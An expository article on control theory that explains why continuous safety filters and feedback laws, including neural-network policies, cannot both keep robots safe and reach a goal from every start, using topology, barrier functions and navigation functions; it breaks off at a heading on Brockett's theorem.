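# Topological limits on continuous safety filters for learned policies

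## What is a safety filter, and why does it matter whether it is continuous?

A safety filter is a module between a controller and the machine it drives. It passes on the controller's proposed action if the action is harmless, and otherwise replaces it with one that keeps the machine out of a set of forbidden states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes uses of the underlying method in cars, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of robots. Engineers also place such filters around neural network policies learned from data, because these policies often perform well but have no proof of safety. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic guarantee for policies trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error without a model of the machine.

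Many filters compute an action that varies continuously with the state of the machine, so a small change in the situation produces a small change in the response. Engineers have good reasons to want this, but continuity also limits what a filter can do. Topology, the study of properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes, makes these limits precise. For some safe regions, no continuous filter or policy can both keep the machine safe and bring it to its goal from every safe start. For some machines, no continuous rule can even keep them safe with a margin against small disturbances.

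### A robot, a pillar and a goal

As an example, a point-sized robot moves on the floor of a round room of radius 5 metres. A round pillar of radius 1 metre stands in the centre, and the goal g is 3 metres east of the centre, at (3, 0). The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the future actions, determines its motion. Here the state is the position x = (x₁, x₂). For a car it would also include heading and speed. The controller chooses an action u at each instant. For this robot the action is its velocity, so its equation of motion is dx/dt = u. A general system has the form dx/dt = f(x, u).

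A feedback law is a rule k that gives the action as a function of the current state, u = k(x). Control engineers usually call it a "controller" and machine-learning researchers a "policy", and Schoellig and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Substituting the law into the equation of motion gives the closed-loop system, dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), which has no free choices.

A simple control law for the robot is k(x) = g − x, which moves it straight toward the goal at a speed equal to the remaining distance. That distance then shrinks as |x(t) − g| = e^(−t) |x(0) − g|, or by a factor of about 2.7 every second. This makes the goal asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start near the goal stay near it and converge to it. The first condition rules out systems where trajectories start near the goal but travel far away before converging. The basin of attraction is the set of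 all starting states whose trajectories converge to the goal, which would be the whole room if there were no pillar.

But the law does not account for the pillar. A robot that starts at (−3, 0), directly behind the pillar as seen from the goal, hits it after about 0.4 seconds. A robot that starts anywhere else in the pillar's "shadow" also hits it. The shadow is a wedge behind the pillar that extends about 19.5 degrees to either side of the line from the goal through the pillar's centre. This law is the nominal policy, meaning the policy whose proposed actions the filter corrects.

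The safe set is the set of states that the robot may occupy, here the ring of floor between the pillar and the wall, including both edges. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves, and control theorists define safety as the forward invariance of the safe set. For machines with momentum, it takes some work to find a set that some controller can make invariant. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car on a race track. A car that is still on the track but too fast for the next bend will soon leave the track whatever it does. The safe set must exclude such states, so the computed safe region shrinks away from the track's edges as the speed rises. The point robot can stop instantly, so its safe set is all the floor that the pillar does not occupy.

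### Three demands on a controller

The weakest requirement is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it. By a theorem Mitio Nagumo published in the 1940s, this can be tested at the boundary of the safe set, where the velocity must always point inward or run along the boundary. The control law k(x) = 0 passes this test because a robot that never moves cannot leave the safe set.

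Strict forward invariance is a stronger condition. *Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) defines it to mean that every trajectory starting in the set, or on its edge, lies in the interior at all later times. This holds if the velocity points inward everywhere on the edge. A motionless robot does not satisfy the condition, because a robot touching the pillar stays there, and the slightest push towards the pillar sends it in. One law that satisfies the condition moves the robot radially towards the circle of radius 3 around the centre, at a speed equal to its distance from that circle. The robot then moves away from the pillar's edge and from the wall at 2 metres per second, so a disturbance weaker than that cannot push it out of the ring.

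Neither law gets the robot to its goal, except from a few starting points. The third demand is to stay safe and reach the goal from every safe starting point. Formally, the safe set must be forward invariant, and the goal must be asymptotically stable with a basin of attraction that contains the whole safe set. Ames and colleagues relate this to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction for programs between safety (bad things never happen) and liveness (good things eventually do). In the room with the pillar, continuous laws can meet the first two demands but not the third. For other machines, such as wheeled robots that cannot slide sideways, continuous laws sometimes cannot achieve even strict safety.

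### The barrier inequality and the filter

Nagumo's test applies only at the edge of the safe set, and a controller that waits until the edge to react must react abruptly. A control barrier function (CBF) extends the test to the interior of the set. It starts with a differentiable function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the pillar, we can use h(x) = |x|² − 1. The wall doesn't need a separate function in this example because the nominal policy points inward there and the filter's corrections never turn it outward.

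The function h is a CBF if at every safe state some available action u satisfies

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ∇h is the gradient of h, and α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast h may fall. Far from the pillar h is large and the robot may approach quickly; at the edge h is zero and may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. With α(h) = h, a robot that starts with h = 3 still has h of at least 1.1 after one second and 0.15 after three, and never reaches zero. An earlier version of the idea required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. Ames and colleagues point out that this is stronger than necessary: in the room it would forbid the robot ever to come closer to the pillar than it already is.

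Two theorems in their paper justify the definition. If h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the edge of the safe set, then any Lipschitz continuous feedback law that satisfies the inequality keeps the set forward invariant. Lipschitz continuity, defined below, is a stronger form of continuity. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some law keeps it invariant, then h is a CBF on it. In principle, therefore, we lose nothing by considering only laws that satisfy the inequality, although the choice of α still affects how cautious the machine is.

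The safety filter picks, among all actions that satisfy the inequality, the one closest to the nominal action:

minimise |u − k(x)|² over u, subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

When the action enters the equation of motion linearly, as it does for many machines, this is a small quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. For the robot, ∇h(x) = 2x, so if α(h) = h, the constraint is 2x · u ≥ −h(x). The following table gives examples for some positions.

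| Position | h | Nominal velocity | dh/dt it would cause | Lowest dh/dt allowed | Filtered velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), between pillar and goal | 3 | (1, 0) | 4 | −3 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 2), beside the pillar | 3 | (3, −2) | −8 | −3 | (3, −0.75) |
| (0, 1), touching its side | 0 | (3, −1) | −2 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| (−2, 0), behind the pillar | 3 | (5, 0) | −20 | −3 | (0.75, 0) |
| (−1, 0), touching it from behind | 0 | (4, 0) | −8 | 0 | (0, 0) |

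The filter removes part of the robot's motion towards the pillar when the robot is beside it and leaves the rest, so the robot slides past. In the last row, the correction leaves no motion, and the robot stands still short of its goal. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) call such resting places undesired equilibria in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*.

The third row also shows that this filter gives plain rather than strict invariance, because the robot moves exactly along the pillar's edge. How much this matters depends on what happens just outside the safe set. Ames and colleagues impose the inequality there too, with a function α that is negative for negative h. A robot that has left the safe set must then move back, and the set as a whole becomes asymptotically stable. If an unmodelled drift pushes the robot towards the pillar at 1 centimetre per second while the filter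 is holding it at the edge, the intrusion settles at about 1 centimetre. A violation this small may be harmless if the engineer has drawn the safe set with a margin, and serious otherwise.

Safety filters can also be built without a CBF. Wang and colleagues describe the general pattern as a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy known to be safe, and a scheme for intervening. One family of filters computes the largest possible safe set in advance, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and in its simplest form switches to the fallback only at the edge of that set. Predictive safety filters, which Schoellig and colleagues compare with CBF and Hamilton–Jacobi filters, skip this computation. At each step they search for a short backup plan that ends in a small region already known to be safe, and change the proposed action only as much as needed for such a plan to exist. These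 methods differ widely in how much computation they need and how much of the safe region they can use. But whenever the filtered action depends only on the current state, the nominal policy and the filter together form a single feedback law. If that law is continuous, the topological limits apply to it regardless of the filter's design.

### Continuity, and why engineers want it

A feedback law is continuous if one can keep the change in the action as small as one likes by keeping the change in the state small enough. It is Lipschitz continuous if there is also a fixed exchange rate between the two, a number L such that

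|k(x) − k(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all states x and y.

The nominal policy g − x has L = 1. A law is locally Lipschitz if every state has a neighbourhood on which some such L exists, even if no single L works everywhere. The square root is continuous at zero but not locally Lipschitz there, because its slope at zero is infinite.

The first reason to want the Lipschitz property is that it makes the trajectory from each starting state unique. Continuity alone guarantees only that some trajectory exists, so the safety proof can fail. Consider a system on a line with dx/dt = −√|x| and safe set x ≥ 0. At the edge, x = 0, the velocity is zero, so Nagumo's boundary condition holds. One solution from x = 0 stays there. Another is x(t) = −t²/4, which leaves the safe set at once, and the equation doesn't determine which one the system follows. This is why Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity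 Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, stress that the usual guarantee for a CBF filter holds only if the filter is locally Lipschitz.

A second, practical reason is to avoid chattering, in which the action flips back and forth many times a second. Suppose a filter leaves the nominal policy alone until the robot touches the pillar and then switches to a fallback that backs away. The robot retreats a little, then the nominal policy takes over and drives it forward again. Wang and colleagues note that switching filters are prone to chattering when the task controller keeps driving towards the boundary, whereas the CBF filter brakes gradually.

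Continuity also limits the effect of sensor error. If the measured position is wrong by 1 centimetre and L = 1, the chosen velocity is wrong by at most 1 centimetre per second. Under a discontinuous law that steers left around the pillar when x₂ ≥ 0 and right when x₂ < 0, an error of a millimetre near the dividing line can reverse the robot's sideways motion. Noise in successive measurements can then make the robot switch back and forth between the two routes until it is too close to the pillar to take either.

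A CBF filter does not automatically have these benefits. Mestres and colleagues discuss a counterexample, due to the mathematician Stephen Robinson, in which the objective and constraints of the optimisation problem are smooth, the objective has a unique minimum and there is room to spare among the permitted actions, yet the resulting controller is not locally Lipschitz. In *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, de Sa and Ames (2026) remark that some CBFs admit no continuous law satisfying the inequality at all. A smooth safe law does exist if the action enters the dynamics linearly and has no bounds, and the CBF is strict, meaning that at every safe state some action satisfies the inequality with a margin. Mestres and colleagues show that the closest-action filter is locally Lipschitz under similar conditions. The function |x|² − 1 is a strict CBF because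 the robot can always move away from the pillar.

A discontinuous law can also behave well. For example, a filter that cancels outward motion only at the edge of the safe set is discontinuous. But if the set is convex, meaning it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the filter can still produce unique trajectories that stay inside. Continuity is a convenient sufficient condition for good behaviour, and designers can give it up, though doing so has its own drawbacks.

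Neural-network policies are usually Lipschitz continuous, even when they weren't designed to be. A standard network alternates linear maps with simple nonlinear functions called activations, all of which are continuous. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists L as 1 for the common activations ReLU and tanh, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. For a linear layer, L is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a finite upper bound on L for the network, though it is often far too high. For example, a network with ReLU activations and three linear layers with stretching factors of 2, 3 and 1.5 has L of at most 9, so a position error of 1 centimetre changes the output velocity by at most 9 centimetres per second.

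Self-attention, the core component of transformer networks, has no single Lipschitz constant for all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. It is still locally Lipschitz, which is enough in a bounded room. A policy built from these parts that outputs a velocity is therefore a continuous feedback law, and the limits on such laws apply to it. If the network instead only scores a few options, such as "left" and "right", and the robot takes the one with the highest score, the action jumps when the highest-scoring option changes, even though the scores vary continuously.

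### Holes and the Euler characteristic

Topologists treat two shapes as equivalent if one can turn into the other by continuous stretching, bending and shrinking, without tearing. The ring of floor around the pillar can shrink onto the circle of radius 3, with every point sliding along its own radius. A shape is contractible if it can shrink to a single point within itself. The empty room is contractible because multiplying every position by a factor that falls steadily from 1 to 0 brings the whole disc to its centre without leaving the room. A room with a pillar of any size is not contractible, because a loop of string around the pillar cannot tighten to a point without passing through the pillar.

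The Euler characteristic, written χ, is a whole number that remains the same under such deformations. To compute it for a flat region or a surface, cut the shape into cells, which are points, edges that end at points, and faces without holes that edges enclose. Then

χ = points − edges + faces.

For shapes of higher dimension the alternating sum continues, with three-dimensional cells subtracted, four-dimensional cells added, and so on. The result does not depend on how the shape is cut into cells. A triangle has three corners, three sides and one face, so χ = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. A square with one diagonal gives 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. Both are topologically discs, and the division of a disc with the fewest cells has one point on the rim, one edge that runs around the rim back to that point, and one face, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

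A ring with a point on each rim and a cut joining the two points has two points, three edges (the two rims and the cut) and one face, so χ = 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. Each further hole adds one point and two edges (its rim and a cut to the outer rim), which lowers χ by one.

| Shape | Points | Edges | Faces | χ | Contractible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Ring (disc with one hole) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | no |
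| Disc with two holes | 3 | 5 | 1 | −1 | no |
| Disc with n holes, n ≥ 1 | n + 1 | 2n + 1 | 1 | 1 − n | no |
| Surface of a sphere | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |

Deformation lets us compute χ for safe sets that are hard to picture. Kvalheim and Koditschek consider a wheeled robot that films an experiment at the centre of a round arena. It must keep a minimum distance from the centre, avoid n obstacles and never face away from the experiment. Its state consists of two numbers for position and one for heading, so the safe set is a three-dimensional region with no obvious cell count. But from any permitted heading the robot can turn on the spot to face the centre, and this turning continuously shrinks the safe set onto the states in which the robot faces the centre. There is one such state for each permitted position, so these states form a disc with n + 1 holes, and χ = −n.

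The number χ matters because of a theorem of Henri Poincaré and Heinz Hopf. If a bounded region with a smooth edge has χ ≠ 0, and a continuous velocity field points into the region all along the edge, then the velocity must be zero somewhere inside. In the empty room, a continuous law that always steers the robot away from the wall must therefore have at least one point where the robot's velocity is zero. The theorem doesn't apply to the ring, which has χ = 0. There, adding a steady circulation to the law that moves the robot towards the circle of radius 3 makes the robot go round the pillar for ever without stopping anywhere.

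Every contractible shape has Euler characteristic χ = 1, but a shape that is not contractible can also have a nonzero χ. A room with two pillars, for example, has χ = −1. The obstacle to reaching a goal from everywhere arises when the shape is not contractible, and one pillar is enough to cause it. For machines that cannot move in every direction, the obstacle to strict safety arises when χ is not zero. It therefore affects an empty room (χ = 1) and a room with two pillars, but not a room with one pillar (χ = 0).

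## Why can no continuous controller steer around an obstacle from every starting point?

The control theorist Eduardo Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, describes a dog trying to reach a cat on the far side of a barrier. The cat doesn't move, and the dog chooses its direction from its current position alone. From some positions it runs past the left end of the barrier, and from others past the right end. If its direction flips from left to right somewhere between these positions, the control law is discontinuous. If the direction turns gradually instead, at some position in between the dog runs straight at the barrier or stands still, and from there it never reaches the cat.

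The picture is persuasive but doesn't prove the claim, because a continuous law might send the dog along spirals or other complicated paths. A topological argument rules out all such laws at once.

### The loop argument

Suppose that some continuous law keeps the robot in the round room safe and brings it to the goal at (3, 0) from every safe start. An imaginary robot stands at every point of the circle of radius 2 metres around the centre, so the robots form a closed ring around the pillar, which has a radius of 1 metre. They all start at the same moment and follow the law without affecting one another.

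At any later moment the robots still form a closed loop, because robots that start close together are still close together after a fixed time. The loop moves continuously and never touches the pillar. Its winding number, which counts how many times it goes around the pillar, is always a whole number and could change only if the loop passed through the pillar, so it stays at its starting value of 1.

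But all the robots converge to the goal. After a long enough time the whole loop lies within 1 metre of (3, 0), in a disc that does not contain the pillar. A loop inside that disc has winding number 0. This contradicts the previous paragraph, so no such law exists.

The proof needs one moment at which every robot is near the goal, and there are infinitely many robots. Because the goal is stable, there is a small disc D around it such that any robot in D stays within 1 metre of the goal from then on. Each robot eventually enters D, and its near neighbours on the starting ring are also in D at that time, so they too stay within 1 metre afterwards. Finitely many of these groups of neighbours cover the ring, so every robot is within 1 metre of the goal from the latest of their entry times onwards. Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational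 motion*, give this proof for a general class of state spaces, including the ring of floor without its edges, which is a circle of directions with an interval of distances attached to each.

### What the argument assumes

The robots form an unbroken loop only if each robot's position after a fixed time depends continuously on its starting point. A locally Lipschitz controller guarantees this, as does any continuous controller that gives each starting point a unique trajectory. A controller whose output jumps across a line behind the pillar breaks the loop there, so the argument no longer leads to a contradiction.

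The argument also requires the starting points to surround the obstacle. If the robot always begins in the eastern half of the room, no ring of starting points encloses the pillar, so the argument does not apply.

The reason the goal has to be stable as well as attracting is less obvious. Bhat and Bernstein give an example on a circle, dθ/dt = sin²(θ/2), where θ is an angle. The angle never decreases, and from every start it converges to 0 or to a full turn, which is the same point. We can build a law for the room from this example by taking the earlier law, which moves the robot radially towards the circle of radius 3, and adding an anticlockwise motion around the pillar at speed (|x| − x₁)/2. The combined law is smooth on the ring of floor, keeps the robot safe and brings it to the goal from every safe start.

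However, the goal is unstable under this law. If something pushes the robot 10 centimetres anticlockwise from the goal, the robot makes a lap of almost 19 metres around the pillar instead of turning back, and takes about four minutes to come within 10 centimetres of the goal again. Few engineers would accept such a controller, so the stability assumption excludes little of practical value.

### Basins have no holes

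The loop argument is a special case of a theorem about basins of attraction, which Sontag credits to John Milnor. The basin of an asymptotically stable point is always diffeomorphic to Euclidean space, meaning that a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse takes the basin onto the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional space. The intuition is that if time runs backwards, a small ball around the stable point grows until it fills the basin, stretching without tearing or forming a hole.

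A basin in the plane therefore has no holes, so it cannot contain a ring of starts around the pillar. The failing starts must include a connected set that joins the pillar to the wall, since otherwise a loop of successful starts could surround the pillar. The following law fails only on a line between the two, which is the smallest failing set possible in this sense. The robot moves towards the circle of radius 3 as before, and its angle around the pillar, measured from the goal, obeys dθ/dt = −sin θ. It takes the shorter way round to the goal from everywhere except the line from (−1, 0) to (−5, 0), directly behind the pillar. On that line sin θ = 0, so the robot's angle doesn't change and it comes to rest at (−3, 0). Removing this line from the ring of floor leaves a single piece without a hole.

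A similar result holds when the target is a set of states rather than a point. Kvalheim and Koditschek use the fact that an asymptotically stable set has the same cohomology as its basin, which roughly means that the two have the same number of pieces and of holes of each dimension. The circle of radius 3 has one hole, like the ring of floor, and the earlier law that moves the robot radially towards it succeeds from every safe start. A disc-shaped parking area beside the pillar has no hole, so enlarging the goal from a point to a disc does not help. Two separate charging points also fail, because they form two pieces and the floor is one. Even in an empty plane with no obstacle, no continuous law can make a circle stable and attract the robot to it from every start, because the circle has a hole and the plane has none.

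In three dimensions, the argument depends on the obstacle's shape. The robot's loop argument also applies to a drone flying around a pillar that reaches from floor to ceiling. But a loop around a floating ball can slip over the top and shrink to a point, so a ring of starts gives no contradiction. The ball requires a sphere of starts that encloses it. If every drone on that sphere flew safely to a goal beside the ball, the sphere would shrink to the goal without touching the ball. This is impossible because the number of times the sphere wraps around the ball is, like the winding number, a whole number that cannot change. In n dimensions, a ball-shaped obstacle requires an (n − 1)-dimensional sphere of starts.

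### Clocks and continuous memory do not help

Letting the control law depend on time, u = k(t, x), does not remove this obstruction, at least if the goal must be stable in a uniform sense. *Retraction obstruction to time-varying stabilization* proves this for state spaces that are fibre bundles over a compact space, a class that includes the ring around a single pillar. Sontag notes that time-varying laws often overcome other obstructions to continuous control.

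A short derivation using the loop argument extends the result to any number of pillars. If all the imaginary robots start at clock time zero, they still form a closed loop that cannot cross a pillar, whether or not the law changes with time. The clock matters only in the last step, where robots that have entered the small disc D must stay near the goal. This holds if the same disc D works at all clock times, which "uniform" stability guarantees.

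Without uniformity, a continuous law can succeed. Keep the same motion towards the circle of radius 3, and let the angle obey

dθ/dt = [(t − 1)(1 − cos θ) − 2 sin θ] / (t + 1).

The substitution z = cot(θ/2) turns this into a linear equation, whose solution shows that the robot reaches the goal from every safe start and that the goal is stable at every clock time. But the margin of stability shrinks with time. After t seconds, the robot returns directly only from anticlockwise pushes shorter than about 6/t metres. At ten minutes the limit is about 1 centimetre, and a longer push sends the robot all the way around the pillar. As t grows, the equation for the angle approaches dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ, which is Bhat and Bernstein's unstable example at twice the speed.

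A controller with continuous internal memory has a second state z that evolves by dz/dt = q(x, z), and it chooses u = k(x, z). To apply the loop argument, we start every robot on the ring with the same memory and track only their positions. Their loop would have to shrink to the goal without crossing the pillar, which is the same contradiction as before. Bhat and Bernstein draw this conclusion for their class of spaces.

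Belabbas and Ko (2024) prove a more general version in *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization*, showing that continuous dynamic feedback can globally stabilise a point only if the state space is contractible. This holds whether the controller's memory must settle to a fixed value or may keep changing after the machine reaches its goal. It also holds if the memory is attached to the state space with a twist, as a Möbius strip attaches an interval to each point of a circle. The limit does not apply when the memory can jump, as in switching controllers, because robots in neighbouring states can then follow different modes.

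### At least one saddle for each obstacle

The loop argument shows that the controller fails from some starting points, but not what happens to the trajectories that begin there. The full form of the Poincaré–Hopf theorem gives part of the answer. It uses an integer, called the index, that is defined for each isolated equilibrium. In the plane, the index is the number of anticlockwise turns the velocity arrow makes as we go once anticlockwise around a small circle enclosing the equilibrium. Around a stable equilibrium where all the arrows point inward, the arrow turns once anticlockwise, so the index is 1. It is also 1 where all the arrows point outward. Around a saddle, the arrow turns once clockwise, so the index is −1.

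The theorem states that if the velocity points into a bounded planar region all along its edge, and the region contains finitely many equilibria, their indices sum to the region's Euler characteristic. Kvalheim and Koditschek note that it holds for velocity fields that are merely continuous. Since χ = 1 − M for a disc with M obstacles, and an asymptotically stable goal has index 1, the indices of the undesired equilibria satisfy

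sum of undesired indices = (1 − M) − 1 = −M.

An equilibrium is non-degenerate if the linear approximation to the motion near it has no zero eigenvalue. In the plane, such an equilibrium has index −1 if it is a saddle and 1 otherwise. If all the equilibria are non-degenerate, there must be M saddles, plus one for each undesired equilibrium of another type. A room with two pillars might have two saddles, or three saddles and a point where the robot gets stuck from a whole area of starting positions. If degenerate equilibria are allowed, a single one of index −2 could replace the two saddles.

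The laws above fit this count. The law dθ/dt = −sin θ has one saddle, at (−3, 0), which attracts the robot radially and repels it in both directions around the pillar. The law that always moves the robot anticlockwise has no undesired equilibrium. Near its goal, the velocity never has a clockwise component, so the arrow cannot make a full turn. The goal therefore has index 0, and the total is 0, as it must be on the ring.

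In three dimensions, with M separate ball-shaped obstacles in a ball-shaped room, the indices of the undesired equilibria again sum to −M. The typical undesired equilibrium is a saddle behind a ball as seen from the goal. It attracts the drone along one direction and repels it along the other two. Wang and Tayebi (2024) conclude from these saddles, in *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance*, that almost global stability is the best a continuous, time-invariant law can achieve in such a room.

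### Navigation functions reach this limit

Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon showed that this best case is attainable. They used artificial potentials, a method in which the designer assigns a height to every point on the floor and the robot moves downhill. Earlier designs had added up a repelling hill for each obstacle. Koditschek (1989) recounts in *Autonomous Mobile Robots Controlled by Navigation Functions* that adding more obstacles eventually produced false valleys where the robot stalled. The hills were also infinitely high at the obstacles, which would require forces no motor can supply.

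Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, define a navigation function as a function φ from the safe set to the interval from 0 to 1 with four properties:

- It is analytic, a strong form of smoothness.
- Its only minimum is at the goal.
- All its critical points, where the gradient vanishes, are non-degenerate.
- It equals 1 everywhere on the edge of the safe set and is smaller inside.

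The robot then follows dx/dt = −∇φ(x). Since φ is highest on the edge, the robot always moves away from the edge. It reaches the goal from every starting point except those in a set of zero volume.

Their construction applies to a ball-shaped workspace with any number of separate ball-shaped obstacles, in any dimension. For each obstacle with centre qⱼ and radius ρⱼ, let βⱼ(x) = |x − qⱼ|² − ρⱼ². For the outer wall, with radius ρ₀, let β₀(x) = ρ₀² − |x|². Multiplying all of these together gives a function β that vanishes exactly on the edges. The navigation function is

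φ(x) = |x − g|² / (|x − g|²ᵏ + β(x))^(1/k),

where k is a whole number that the designer chooses. The theorem states that φ has all four properties once k is large enough. The proof shows that raising k pushes the unwanted critical points towards the obstacles. Close to an obstacle, the landscape slopes down along its surface on both sides of such a point, so the point cannot be a minimum.

In the example room, β(x) = (25 − |x|²)(|x|² − 1), and φ has just one critical point besides the goal. It is a saddle on the line behind the pillar:

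| k | Position of the saddle | Distance from the pillar's edge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−2.43, 0) | 1.43 m |
| 5 | (−1.51, 0) | 0.51 m |
| 10 | (−1.23, 0) | 0.23 m |

For all three values of k, the starting points from which the controller fails form the same 4-metre line from the pillar to the wall. Changing k moves the saddle point along the line but cannot remove the line.

Koditschek had already examined the topological limits of the method in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* (1987). In the 1989 review, Koditschek calls global stability by a smooth, memoryless, time-invariant control law "hopeless" except in trivially simple problems. The review also reports that smooth navigation functions exist on every compact, connected, smooth manifold with boundary, which surprised Koditschek. So if a fully actuated robot with perfect information can reach the goal, some navigation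 function will guide it there from almost every starting point.

This existence theorem doesn't provide a formula. *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990) extends the ball construction to any space that can be smoothly deformed into a room with balls removed, because a navigation function remains one under such a change of coordinates. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) builds the deformations for obstacles made of overlapping star-shaped pieces, including some with sharp corners. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (Lang and Rimon, 2026) constructs polynomial navigation functions for three-dimensional spaces with spherical and cylindrical obstacles, some of which may intersect in pairs.

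### Does a failing set of zero volume matter?

One could argue that the obstruction is harmless. The failing starts form a line in a room, and a robot that starts at a random position has no chance of starting exactly on that line. Even if it does, the slightest disturbance moves it off the line, and it then goes to the goal.

Elamvazhuthi (2026), in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*, turns this reply into a theorem. The robot follows a control law that heads straight for the goal, with random noise added to its velocity. The strength of the noise equals the squared distance from the goal, so it falls to zero on arrival, and the model reflects the robot whenever it reaches an edge. If the pull towards the goal is strong enough, the robot converges to the goal with probability one from every start, even though both the law and the strength of the noise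 vary smoothly with position. The theorem does not guarantee that this happens quickly. With a non-convex obstacle, Elamvazhuthi finds that the system might show metastability, staying in one region for a long time before the noise moves it out.

The reply is weaker when disturbances are not random. Under the law dθ/dt = −sin θ, a robot on the circle of radius 3 near the failing line moves away from it at about 1 centimetre per second for each centimetre of distance. A steady drift of 1 centimetre per second towards the line can therefore hold back any robot that starts within 1 centimetre of it, so the failing line becomes a strip with positive area. A robot that starts outside the strip can also take a long time to get away, which matters if it has a deadline.

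Starting positions are often not random. People park robots against walls, line them up with doorways and leave pendulums hanging straight down. If the failing set contains such a position, the controller can fail repeatedly even though the set has zero volume. A designer can sometimes move the failing set away from these positions, since topology requires a cut from the pillar to the wall but doesn't fix where it runs.

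Finally, the set of starts that miss the goal has zero volume only if every undesired equilibrium is a saddle or a repelling point and the robot has nowhere else to end up, such as an attracting closed orbit. Rimon and Koditschek had to prove that their function has no false minima. A safety filter placed around an arbitrary nominal policy has no such guarantee and can create equilibria that attract a whole region of starts. Still, almost global convergence is usually enough for a well-designed control law in a known environment with only random disturbances.

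### Rotations have the same problem without any obstacle

The possible headings of a turning body form a circle, which has a hole even without an obstacle. Bhat and Bernstein show that, as a result, no continuous feedback law can globally stabilise a resting position of a mechanical system with a rotational degree of freedom. The loop argument applies here to copies of the body that start at rest, one at each heading. If all the copies came to rest at the same heading, the circle of headings would shrink to a point within itself, which is impossible.

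The conclusion does not depend on the forces involved. Jongeneel and Moulay's *Topological Obstructions to Stability and Stabilization* illustrates this with a pendulum that a motor at its axis must hold upright. Whatever the friction and inertia, no continuous torque law can bring the pendulum upright from every starting angle and speed and keep it stable there.

Some published controllers seem to contradict the theorem because their output is not a function of the system's physical state. Consider a body with unit moment of inertia that turns about a fixed axis, with angle θ, angular velocity ω and control torque u = −kθ − cω. For positive k and c, the body behaves like a damped spring, and θ converges to 0 from every start. But the angles 0, 2π and 4π describe the same physical heading, and the law assigns a different torque to each.

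Bhat and Bernstein call the result unwinding. If k = 1 and c = 2, and the angle counter reads 4π when the body is at rest at its target, then θ(t) = 4π(1 + t)e^(−t). The body speeds up to about 4.6 radians per second and makes two full turns before stopping in the same position. Resetting the counter to keep the angle between −π and π prevents unwinding. The torque then jumps when the body faces directly away from the target, so the law is discontinuous and the theorem no longer applies.

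Satellites have this problem in three dimensions. Engineers often describe a satellite's attitude, or orientation, by a unit quaternion, which is four numbers whose squares sum to 1. Each attitude corresponds to two quaternions, q and −q. If a controller steers towards only one of them, a satellite that starts at rest very close to the desired attitude can rotate through a large angle before returning to it. Bhat and Bernstein also point out that two published claims of global stability for quaternion controllers are wrong, because the closed-loop systems have two equilibria.

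A continuous law that gives the same command at θ and θ + 2π, such as u = −k sin θ − cω, avoids unwinding but has a second equilibrium at θ = π. As in the room with the pillar, this equilibrium is a saddle, and the system converges to the target from almost every starting state. Belabbas and Ko prove that, on closed spaces such as the circle, adding continuous memory can reduce the failing set to a single combined state of machine and memory only if the designer attaches the memory with a twist.

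For pointing tasks, a forbidden zone can remove the obstruction. The directions in which a telescope can point form a sphere, and no continuous law brings the telescope to one direction from all others. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) explains that removing one zone from the sphere, such as the directions near the Sun, leaves a copy of Euclidean space, on which a continuous law can succeed from every permitted start. If the telescope must also avoid the Moon, the permitted directions form a ring, and again no continuous law can succeed from every permitted start.

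## When do a system's own dynamics rule out a continuous controller, even with no obstacle?

Suppose a wheeled robot on an empty floor must stop at the origin facing east, and it is now 1 metre north of the origin, already facing east. The point robot of the earlier examples would move straight south. Wheels do not roll sideways, so the wheeled robot has to turn, drive and turn back, or work its way across by driving back and forth. With these manoeuvres it can reach any position and heading, although at any instant it can move in only some directions. Control theorists call such a system nonholonomic.

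The robot's state consists of its position (x₁, x₂) and its heading θ. Its actions are the forward speed u₁ and the turning rate u₂:

dx₁/dt = u₁ cos θ, dx₂/dt = u₁ sin θ, dθ/dt = u₂.

Sontag describes the missing directions as "virtual obstacles". They limit continuous laws more severely than a pillar does. By the loop argument, no continuous law succeeds from every start around the pillar, but many succeed from every start near the goal. For the wheeled robot, no continuous law makes the goal asymptotically stable, even for starts within a millimetre of it.

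### Brockett's theorem

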